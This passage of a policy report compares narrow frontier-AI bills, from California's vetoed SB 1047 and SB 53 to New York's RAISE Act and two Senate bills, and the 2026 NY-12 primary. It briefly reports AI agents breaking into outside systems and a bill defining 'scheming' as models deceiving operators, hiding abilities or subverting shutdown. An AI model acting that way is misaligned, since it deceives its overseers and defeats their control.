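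SB 1047 would have required developers to guard against "critical harms", which the bill defines in detail (AGORA archive of AI laws, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024)). The definition covers chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that cause mass casualties, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that kill many people or do at least $500 million of damage. It also covers harm on that scale from a model that acts with little human supervision and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, as well as other harms of comparable severity. It does not mention discrimination, job losses or deepfakes.

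Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harm and when it would order a shutdown. The developer had to publish the protocol, minus trade secrets and other sensitive details, and the attorney general could ask for the full version. A shutdown meant stopping the training run and every copy the developer controlled, but not copies other people had already downloaded.

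SB 1047 would have required developers, before releasing a covered model, to assess whether it could cause a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. It would have barred them from releasing a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and from punishing employees who reported dangers. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general, and from 2026 an independent auditor would have checked their compliance every year. Owners of large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model.

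The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused death, injury, damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, those maximums were about $10 million and $30 million. Courts could also award damages. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would approve the thresholds and the rules for audits.

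One part of the bill had little to do with catastrophe. Wiener wanted California to plan CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster that would widen access to computing power beyond the large companies. A consortium that included unions, ethicists and consumer advocates would design it, and the plan would lapse unless legislators funded it. CalCompute may have helped to keep the bill's supporters together. After the veto, three of them, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, issued a joint statement, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). The first is an AI safety group, the second is the youth organisation that Leicht later presented as a model, and the third works mainly on economic policy. The actors' union also supported the bill, so the coalition behind it was fairly broad even though the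 bill itself was narrow.

The legislature still changed the frontier rules considerably. Successive digests of *SB 1047* on CalMatters' bill-tracking site show that an earlier version would have created a Frontier Model Division in the state government and made developers certify their compliance to it under penalty of perjury. Legislators removed the division and replaced the certification with a signed statement to the attorney general. The ban on release had covered models that risked being able to "cause or enable" a critical harm, and legislators narrowed it to models that risked actually causing or "materially" enabling one. But they also moved the start of the audits up from 2028 to 2026. Parts of SB 1047 therefore got weaker even though the bill contained almost nothing else to bargain over, unlike the packages in which advocates worry that frontier rules will weaken while partners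 bargain over their own clauses.

### The votes and the veto message

According to *SB 1047*, an entry in an online wiki on AI risk, the bill passed the Senate by 32 to 1 and the Assembly by 48 to 16. The Senate vote took place in May, before the Assembly amended the bill, and senators approved the amended text at the end of August. Legislators did not try to override the governor's veto, which would have required two thirds of each house. In the 80-seat Assembly, that means 54 votes, six more than the bill had received.

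SB 1047 won the votes that Leicht's critics say a narrow bill cannot get without popular partners, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, he made two complaints about the bill's scope and one about its evidence (Newsom 2024).

Newsom objected first that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. Wiener could have met this objection by regulating more developers, without adding new subjects to the bill. For example, he could have covered small models trained on biological data, as Biden had done with his lower threshold of 10^23 operations.

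The complaint also had some merit. The state agency could have lowered the computing threshold as the technology changed, but the law would not have covered a dangerous model that cost less than $100 million to train. Three months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model close to the best of its time, and put the cost of the final training run at less than $6 million.

Newsom's other complaint about scope was that the bill took no account of whether a system worked in a "high-risk" setting, helped to make important decisions or handled sensitive data. AI ethics advocates reason in much the same way. Software that screens job applicants or advises on bail can do harm because of where an employer or a court uses it, and its training cost hardly matters. A bill based on how AI is used would have to deal with discrimination and privacy, so here Newsom came closest to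 faulting SB 1047 for not being a package.

In the next sentence, though, Newsom complained that the bill set "stringent standards" for even the most basic functions if a large system performed them. He found the bill too narrow because it ignored small models, and too broad because it covered harmless uses of large ones. The second objection is hard to act on for a general-purpose model, because a developer cannot know before release which customers will want help with spreadsheets and which with a pathogen. This is the usual argument for applying frontier rules to the model instead of its uses.

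Newsom's complaint about evidence was that the bill lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He pointed to the US AI Safety Institute as a source of forthcoming scientific guidance. But SB 1047 required California's audit rules to be consistent with that institute's guidance, so the bill already included part of what he asked for. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi argued more broadly that most of the "safeguards and policies" in the bill amounted to having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it.

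Newsom also made large concessions. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, said that safety protocols "must be adopted", and rejected the view that the state had no business regulating risks to national security. He then contrasted SB 1047 with more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous 30 days. The European Audiovisual Observatory counts 17 and describes them as mainly about deepfakes and digital likeness.

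Most of those other bills were narrow too. Newsom signed one on election deepfakes and another on digital replicas of actors, so he did not object to bills with a single subject. If his veto message is a fair guide, he disliked SB 1047 because it chose which models to regulate by size and addressed a danger that had not yet appeared. A coalition with AI ethics advocates could have helped with the second objection by adding harms that had already appeared, but it would have done little about the first unless the frontier rules themselves changed.

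### How far to believe the message

Newsom's veto message leaves out most of the debate over the bill. Brice (2024) reports in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* that the technology industry lobbied intensely against SB 1047 because, without a federal law, it would have set the standard for the whole country. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. Newsom did not mention the lobbying, but he opened by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he warned against curtailing innovation.

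Newsom also did not mention liability. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) gives some prominence to the attorney general's power to hold developers liable, which was among the provisions companies had most reason to fear. Newsom wrote only that there should be "severe consequences for bad actors", and "bad actors" could equally mean terrorists who misuse a model or the company that built it.

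Open-weight models are missing as well. A company that publishes a model's weights lets anyone download, run and alter it. Under SB 1047, such a company would have had to take reasonable care that altered copies did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, unless whoever altered them had spent enough to count as a developer. Opponents said that no company could promise this and that the bill would therefore discourage open release. Newsom evidently took this seriously. At a technology conference in San Francisco twelve days before the veto, he spoke about the bill's possible chilling effect, especially on open-source developers, and about California's competitive position. He also distinguished demonstrable risks from hypothetical ones and said he could not solve for everything.

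In August 2024 Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley in the House, wrote to Wiener that his bill was skewed towards hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored demonstrated ones, such as misinformation, discrimination and job losses. She and seven other California Democrats then urged Newsom to veto it, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, opposed it publicly. Lofgren's letter is the clearest case of an attack on SB 1047 for being narrow. But she also repeated the industry's concerns about innovation and open-source software, so the letter does not show that she would have supported a wider bill with the same duties.

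All of these opponents were Democrats, like Newsom and Wiener, so the bill's failure can't be explained by voters having come to see catastrophic risk as the other party's issue.

Newsom's objection that SB 1047 was too narrow may not have been his main reason for vetoing it. Saying that a bill protects too few people sounds better than saying it would cost the state's companies too much, and it commits a governor to nothing. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which also covers only frontier models and selects them by computing power, so narrowness cannot have been an absolute bar. The two bills differ most in how much they demanded of developers, which makes the burden on companies the likelier reason for the veto.

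However, Newsom's remarks at the conference show that he doubted hypothetical risks before he wrote his veto message, and Lofgren had complained weeks earlier that the bill left out some harms. The complaint was probably sincere, but not decisive. It still did the bill some damage by giving Newsom a respectable way to reject a safety law while claiming to want more safety. A bill that also dealt with discrimination and deepfakes would have denied him that argument, but he would still have had his arguments about innovation, evidence and thresholds.

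### The Romney group's bill

On 19 December 2024, nearly three months after the veto, Senator Mitt Romney introduced an even narrower bill in Congress, the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act. The effort began that April, when Romney and Jerry Moran, both Republicans, Jack Reed, a Democrat, and Angus King, an independent, sent a plan to the leaders of the Senate's AI working group. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Reed's office, describes the plan as the first in Congress to deal only with extreme risks. Maggie Hassan, another Democrat, joined the four senators for the bill.

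The bill would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by a Senate-confirmed official with national security experience. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or built for fields such as biology, nuclear technology or hacking. The office would have designed a test for each developer to run before release. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Hassan's office, calls this a "take-home test" and compares the process to the government's screening of foreign investments.

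The test compared what a person could do towards building a weapon or mounting a cyberattack with the model's help and without it. The developer would submit its results, and the office could review them within 90 days. If the office found the company had not done enough to reduce the danger, it could forbid release. The company could ask for a second review or appeal to the Commerce Secretary. Anyone who knowingly released a forbidden model would have faced up to ten years in prison, and lesser breaches would have carried fines of up to $1 million a day. The sponsors described the scheme as having a presumption of approval, since a model could be released unless the office forbade it.

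These powers were stronger than anything in SB 1047, which left the initial decision about release to the developer. The senators seem to have tried to make them acceptable by limiting them to a short list of dangers. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) allows the office to require tests for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, and prohibits it from requiring tests for anything else. Later officials could not have stretched the mandate to cover bias or misinformation, which is the safeguard that critics of a broad definition of "AI safety" ask for. The drawback for AI safety advocates is that the list omits loss of human control. The office could have studied that danger and reported on it to Congress, but could not have held back a model because of it.

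The restriction may have helped attract sponsors from both parties, but the bill never got past committee. The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee on the day Romney introduced it, and AIP's record of the bill, *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* (2024), lists no later action. That Congress ended fifteen days later, on 3 January 2025, and every bill it had not passed expired. Romney retired from the Senate the same day. He had called the bill "a starting point for discussion", and ARI, an advocacy group, had welcomed it in *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks* as a launchpad for the next Congress, so hardly anyone expected it to pass in December.

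The bill is therefore almost useless as a test of narrow legislation, because no committee debated it and no senator had to vote on it. The plan behind it is slightly better evidence. It had been public since April, had respected sponsors from both parties, and included no second subject that might have put anyone off, yet the Senate did not take it up in eight months.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

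Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after Newsom's veto. Their bill would set up a compulsory testing programme in the Energy Department, which looks after America's nuclear weapons.

Every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part in the programme and hand over anything the department asked for, including code, training data and model weights. A company that released a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day. Government testers would try to break through the model's safeguards as skilled attackers would. They would also look for signs of "scheming", which the bill defines as deceiving human operators, such as by hiding abilities or trying to subvert a shutdown. Within 360 days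 the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with options for licensing. It would also have to prepare options for preventing or managing superintelligence, up to nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The bill used alarming language but gave the government less immediate power than Romney's did. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) requires developers to take part in tests but does not require their models to pass, so a company that had cooperated fully could release a model that the testers had found dangerous. Hawley and Blumenthal wanted to gather evidence first and let Congress decide on limits later, which is roughly what Newsom had asked for.

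The bill is also a little broader than the frontier-only label suggests. Its list of incidents to test for starts with loss of control and attacks by foreign adversaries, but also includes "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill as covering national security, civil liberties and labour protections. This is an overstatement, because the bill gives workers no protections and only requires testers to look for harm to labour markets. Still, a conservative Republican added jobs and civil liberties to a bill about superintelligence without turning it into a package or weakening its frontier rules.

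It did not advance the bill either. The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and in June 2026 Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025), a bill-tracking page, still listed that referral as the latest action.

Events then gave the sponsors a very good opportunity. AI agents had broken into outside computer systems over the summer, and in September current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products might threaten human existence. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to the leaders of Congress to demand a vote. They argued that the break-ins had removed any doubt about what such agents could do, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

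Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that ran past the November elections, and warned against smothering innovation. Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax two weeks before he had the companies sign his own safety accord. According to Stanciuc, senators of both parties told the Associated Press that no legislation would advance. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, listed other things Congress had failed to finish, including a budget, and asked whether anyone really thought it would "get AI done".

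Another problem for the bill was that Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the committee that held it, was negotiating a different AI safety bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, quote him on 29 September as saying that they had no agreement and that his committee could not take up a bill until after the election. A day later Hawley was promoting another idea, a law to make companies liable for attacks by their AI agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes him as at odds with much of his party and with the White House.

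There had been no recorded vote by early December 2026, despite the push for one. By then attention in Congress had shifted to newer bills, none of which had become law.

In the September coverage, lawmakers named three obstacles: the election calendar, the lack of a deal between the parties, and a president who did not want regulation. Little in that coverage suggests that the bill's scope was the problem. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) also connects the lack of consensus to Trump's opposition. Some senators did think that a smaller bill would have better odds. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, report that John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, considered his own proposal the only feasible one in the near term. It called only for a "kill switch", which the companies themselves would control.

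Kennedy planned to seek unanimous consent, a shortcut that lets the Senate pass a bill at once if no senator objects. At about the same time, a Republican objection blocked a separate AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Without the shortcut, most bills need the support of 60 of the 100 senators, so a bill on a narrow subject has to attract many votes from both parties.

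### Would a broader bill have done better?

| | SB 1047 | Romney group's bill | Hawley-Blumenthal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | Over 10^26 operations, if general-purpose or built for certain dangerous fields | Over 10^26 operations |
| Dangers covered | Weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes by a model, comparable harms | Weapons and cyberattacks only | Loss of control, attacks by adversaries, infrastructure; also civil liberties, competition and jobs |
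| What could stop a release? | A legal duty on the developer, which the attorney general could enforce | A decision by the new office | Refusing to take part in testing |
| Furthest point | Governor's desk | Referral to committee | Referral to committee |

All three bills failed, but most bills do. Only one or two in every hundred bills introduced in Congress become law, and Newsom vetoed roughly one in six of those that reached him in 2024. The three cases show that being narrow is not enough for a bill to pass. They are much weaker evidence on whether a package would have done better, since nobody put the same rules into a package in the same year.

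The closest comparison in California gives little support to the idea that a broader coalition would have saved SB 1047. AB 2930, a 2024 bill by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have required companies to check automated decision systems for discrimination. It would have regulated AI according to its use in important decisions, as Newsom's veto message recommended. Senators narrowed it to employment, and Bauer-Kahan dropped it at the end of August, so it did not get as far as SB 1047. Combining the two bills would have drawn in every employer and landlord who uses such software, along with their lobbyists. The combined bill might also have violated the state constitution's rule limiting each bill to one subject, although courts interpret that rule generously.

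The invented numbers from the start of this report help show how such failures should affect an advocate's strategy. The narrow bill had a 20% chance of passing and the package had a 50% chance, so the package was the better choice if the frontier rules had more than a 40% chance of surviving in it. If the advocate concludes from the record that the narrow bill's chance is really 10%, the break-even point falls to 0.10 ÷ 0.50, or 20%, and the package looks much more attractive. But if the obstacles that halved the narrow bill's chance would also halve the package's, to 25%, the break-even point returns to 0.10 ÷ 0.25, or 40%, and the failures are no reason to change strategy.

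Most of these obstacles would also have faced a broader package containing the same frontier rules. They include industry lobbying, the fear of liability, the end of a Congress, an approaching election and a hostile president. The exception is Newsom and Lofgren's complaint that SB 1047 neglected harms people could already see, though both had other reasons to oppose the bill.

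## Narrow bills that passed: California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California and New York both enacted laws in 2025 that apply only to frontier AI. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September, and Governor Kathy Hochul of New York, also a Democrat, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December. Both laws are about as narrow as the vetoed SB 1047, but they demand much less of developers.

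### The report Newsom asked for

At the time of the veto, Newsom asked three experts to advise California on governing generative AI: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their working group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), in June 2025. The report set out eight principles under the motto "trust but verify", without endorsing any particular bill. It recommended that developers disclose their safety practices and pre-release tests, that whistleblowers and outside evaluators have legal protection, that there be a system for reporting harm after release, and that officials be able to revise thresholds as the technology changed.

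Newsom had complained that SB 1047 ignored the settings in which people use AI. Yet the working group followed what it understood to be his wishes, focusing on frontier models and leaving out jobs, the environmental effects of data centres and many kinds of misuse. If he had wanted a package bill, this was a good opportunity to ask for one.

The group also addressed his complaint about evidence. Bommasani and colleagues argued that lawmakers should consider modelling, simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other technologies, as well as harm that has already happened. This helped AI safety advocates, because counting only past harm would rule out almost any law on catastrophic risk.

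Wiener had begun the year with a modest bill that protected whistleblowers and revived CalCompute, the public computing cluster from SB 1047. The Senate passed it 37 to 0 in May, before the bill put its main duties on developers. In July he added safety frameworks and incident reports, and MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the working group had given him the green light. The Senate passed the final text 29 to 8 in September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

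### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, but most of its requirements apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The harm must result from a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

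A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it tests for such risks, reduces them and protects its model weights. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Every three months it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

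All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. They may not punish safety staff who report a serious danger. A large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident or breaking its own framework.

The law sets no minimum standard for what a framework must contain, so a company can comply by writing a lax framework and following it. Writing a stricter one exposes the company to more legal risk.

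| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main test for coverage | 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | Allowed, with published risk assessments |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required |
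| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Optional, but developers must disclose their use of outside evaluators |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Who can change the thresholds? | A state agency | The legislature, with advice from a state department |
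| Duties on computing clusters | Identify customers who could train a covered model | None |
| CalCompute | Included | Included |

For a model trained with $1 billion of computation, the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $100 million under SB 1047 to $1 million under SB 53. The comparison is not exact, because SB 1047 reserved its largest fines for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. Still, $1 million is only 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company in SB 53's upper tier.

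Wiener made several of these concessions in the last weeks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 11 September, lists the changes made "to address opposition concerns". He dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. He raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. He also limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, so a company has to report stolen model weights only if the theft leads to death or injury.

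Some of these changes went against the advice Newsom had commissioned. The working group had stressed independent evaluation and warned against thresholds based on a developer's size, because small companies can build powerful models. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association took up the second point in a joint letter, citing DeepSeek to argue that SB 53 should focus on a model's risk instead of its developer's revenue. This was close to Newsom's first objection to SB 1047. But the groups also called a $1 million fine excessive for paperwork errors and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations, so opponents who complain that a frontier bill covers too few companies don't necessarily want a stronger one.

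### The RAISE Act before and after Hochul

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores sponsored New York's RAISE Act, which both houses passed in June 2025. The version that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused through a weapon of mass destruction or a crime committed by a model acting alone. It also covered some cheaper models made by distillation, which means training a model on a frontier model's outputs.

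The sponsors had made concessions by then. An early draft required outside audits, which met fierce opposition, according to CSIS. The version that passed had neither an audit requirement nor whistleblower protections. *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a close reading of the bill, calls it "centrally a transparency bill", though the ban on deployment gave it more force than that label suggests.

Hochul had until the end of the year to decide. In *Gov. Hochul Should VETO the RAISE Act*, NetChoice warned of a patchwork of state laws, vague liability and compelled speech. Hochul shared some of these concerns, objecting in her approval memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

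New York governors often sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it afterwards. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that Hochul threatened to replace the bill's whole text with California's law or veto the bill. Her opening proposal copied SB 53 almost word for word, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Legislators won back the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and a new office to oversee AI developers. They also changed some wording so that a company must describe "in detail" how it "handles" risks, while California's law requires it to describe only how it "approaches" them.

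Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027. They repeal the original article and replace it with a new one.

| | RAISE as passed, June 2025 | RAISE as amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers have the main duties? | Those that have spent over $100 million on computation to train frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
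| Releasing a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed, with published risk assessments |
| Which incidents must they report? | Harm, and also thefts, control failures and other events that show a higher risk of it | Mostly events that cause death, injury or a catastrophe |
| Deadline for reports | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 in an emergency |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
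| Who oversees developers? | The attorney general and the state's homeland security division | An office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by developers, with power to write rules; the attorney general can sue |

The change from training costs to revenue matters because some AI companies spend investors' money on very large models before they earn much. City & State notes that the change may also let Chinese developers with lower revenue escape the main duties. But the new office can write rules, which California's legislators did not allow their own officials to do, so New York's requirements may become stricter without another vote.

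### What the allies wanted in return

SB 53 had a broad coalition behind it. Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project sponsored it, and the first two had also campaigned for SB 1047. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) lists as supporters the Future of Life Institute, several AI safety research groups, the state's labour federation, the service workers' union SEIU, Oakland Privacy and Common Sense Media, which works on children and technology. Anthropic also supported the bill.

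The only visible benefit for any of these allies was in CalCompute. The law gives three of the 14 seats on the consortium that will plan the cluster to unions and three to ethicists, consumer advocates and other public interest groups. It also requires the planners to consider how the project could give priority to existing public employees. These provisions have some value to unions, but SB 1047 had contained a similar consortium, and the seats did not replace or weaken any frontier rule. SB 53 contains no clause on chatbots for children, discrimination or layoffs. Supporters may have struck unrecorded private bargains, though child safety groups had separate bills to pursue that year.

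In New York, more than 150 parents wrote to Hochul asking her to sign the RAISE Act as the legislature had passed it, with the ban on dangerous releases intact, even though the bill contained nothing specific to children. Some of them had lost children to what they described as the harms of chatbots and social media. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a group that campaigns against the large technology companies, helped to organise the letter. Accountable Tech (2025), another critic of the industry, also supported the bill and described its purpose as protection against bioweapons, automated crime and other widespread harm.

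This is evidence against the claim that partners always pull effort towards their own causes. It is weaker evidence against Leicht's prediction that a child safety group would not risk its own law to save a frontier clause, because these parents had no clause of their own at stake. They also failed to save the ban, which Hochul agreed to remove within a week of their letter. The Tech Oversight Project then celebrated the signing and praised legislators for having "stood firm". Gounardes and Bores also treated the signing as a victory.

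### Discipline or dilution?

One reading of these laws is that keeping them narrow helped them pass. Wiener, Gounardes and Bores left out subjects that would have brought in new opponents, such as employers who use hiring software. The bills gave critics of diversity policies nothing to attack, and they attracted some Republicans. Every Republican senator who voted on SB 53 in May supported it, and two Republicans, George Borrello and Tony Palumbo, co-sponsored the RAISE Act. Unions, parents and privacy groups helped without adding their own demands to the bills.

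But SB 1047 was just as narrowly focused, and SB 53 differs from it mainly in placing a lighter burden on developers. Anthropic's letter of support for SB 53 suggests that this mattered. The company said the bill would formalise what it and other leading developers already did, and contrasted this with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. CSIS finds the same pattern across the states, where the heaviest proposals failed and those closest to industry practice became law.

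Other things had changed in California by 2025. The working group had given Newsom a respectable basis for signing a bill, and Congress had just considered overriding state AI laws. New York provides a cleaner comparison because Hochul had a single bill that was both narrow and demanding, and she kept its narrow scope but reduced its requirements.

The second reading, that the bills passed because their duties were weakened, therefore fits the evidence better. Narrow bills can be diluted too, and in these two cases the pressure came from industry and the governors, not from coalition partners. A narrow bill may even leave frontier rules more exposed in one respect, because its sponsors have little else to offer when opponents demand concessions. Still, a broader package might not have kept the ban on dangerous releases, since its sponsors might have given up the ban first.

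Accepting a weaker bill can be the right choice. If a strong bill has a 20% chance of passing, as in the invented example at the start of this report, an advocate should prefer a weaker bill that is certain to pass if it is worth more than a fifth as much. SB 53 might meet that test, because it turned voluntary promises into legal duties and gave the state regular information about models inside the companies. But someone who thinks that only the power to stop a release would prevent a catastrophe would consider SB 53 nearly worthless.

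A modest law may also make a stronger one easier to pass. Bores said New York's version proved SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". Illinois went further in 2026 with a law that requires third-party audits, the provision California and New York had dropped. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, according to a local news report that Encode republished. But none of the newer bills that CSIS examined in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York revived SB 1047's shutdown requirement.

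### The race for New York's 12th district

In 2026, Bores ran in the Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler as a congressman from Manhattan. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (political committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with a candidate), had promised in November 2025 to stop him because of the RAISE Act. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Public First Action, a rival network with funding from Anthropic, supported Bores.

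Gothamist's *Micah Lasher wins primary for high profile Manhattan congressional seat* puts outside spending at more than $39 million, according to federal election records. The largest amounts were:

- **For Bores:** about $19 million from groups that favour AI regulation, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. A Politico article reproduced by Encode gives a total of more than $18 million, with roughly $12 million of it from Public First Action.
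- **Against Bores:** about $8 million from Leading the Future.
- **For Micah Lasher:** $10 million from a group backed by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York City.

Micah Lasher won the Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler on 23 June with 39% of the vote. City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026) put his lead over Bores at about four percentage points when news organisations called the race. The Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* ranks the contest as the second most expensive House primary on record, citing the advertising tracker AdImpact.

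The result is poor evidence that Leading the Future can end a politician's career. Lasher was Nadler's chosen successor and had worked for Hochul, and observers expected him to win. He had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, so the industry's money did not keep a supporter of frontier AI rules out of the seat. In his victory speech he told both AI camps that he would not take his cues from them on "protecting our kids, our jobs, our environment". Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) cautions against treating the defeat as a simple success for the industry's super PAC.

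The spending does show that a narrow agenda can still draw organised opposition. Bores's bill covered weapons and rogue models, with nothing on equity or online content, yet he became the network's top target. Leading the Future spent millions against him even after a compromise in which Hochul removed the ban on dangerous releases and cut the fines by 90%. Regulating frontier developers was evidently enough to provoke this opposition, though one race cannot show whether the sponsor of a broader package would have faced more.

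It was also costly for AI safety advocates. Rogelberg gives a national total of nearly $28 million for the super PACs on their side, so about two thirds of their spending in the 2026 elections up to then had gone to one losing candidate. They used up this political capital defending the sponsor of a frontier-only law, not promoting a coalition partner's cause.

Brad Carson, who helps to lead Public First, called the loss "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", because it had shown that advocates could outspend the industry. Nathan Calvin of Encode argued that politicians no longer found Leading the Future especially frightening. Both men have an interest in saying so, but a person familiar with the industry group's strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to run another negative campaign on that scale. Leicht concluded instead that the fight had taught politicians to avoid the subject.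 In Leicht's view, AI money turns every race it enters into a contest about AI, and congressional leaders were already encouraging members not to take a stand. Bores had also warned before the vote that the spending against him would deter other lawmakers, according to Newsday (2026).

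## Britain's promised frontier bill and the European Union's broad AI Act

In June 2024 Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". It won a large majority in July, but by December 2026 it still had not introduced the bill. The European Union's AI Act is much broader, covering everything from social scoring to hiring software, and in August 2026 officials in Brussels began enforcing its rules for frontier models. This contrast counts against the view that narrow bills are safer. But in 2025 British ministers planned to widen their bill to include copyright, and this may have stopped it.

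### Labour's pledge

The manifesto sentence, which PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI Bill* quotes in full, also promised to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes. Parliament did so in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which made it a crime to create such images of adults without their consent. The government never published a draft bill for the pledge on frontier models. The two pledges were never in the same bill, so nobody traded one for the other, though someone who shares Leicht's view would still expect this outcome because voters care far more about deepfakes.

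The first sign that the bill was in trouble came on 17 July 2024 in the King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for new laws. The King said that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. This committed them to very little, and the accompanying list of bills did not include one on AI. According to GZERO Media's *From Sunak to Starmer what's next for AI in the UK*, the government had pulled the bill from the speech at the last minute without saying why.

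That autumn Peter Kyle, then the science and technology secretary, said he would legislate within the next year. The short bill he planned would have legally required the companies to let the AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) test their models, as they had already agreed to do voluntarily. He also promised to launch a consultation shortly. More than a year later, PoliticsHome complained that it had still not begun.

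### Washington or copyright?

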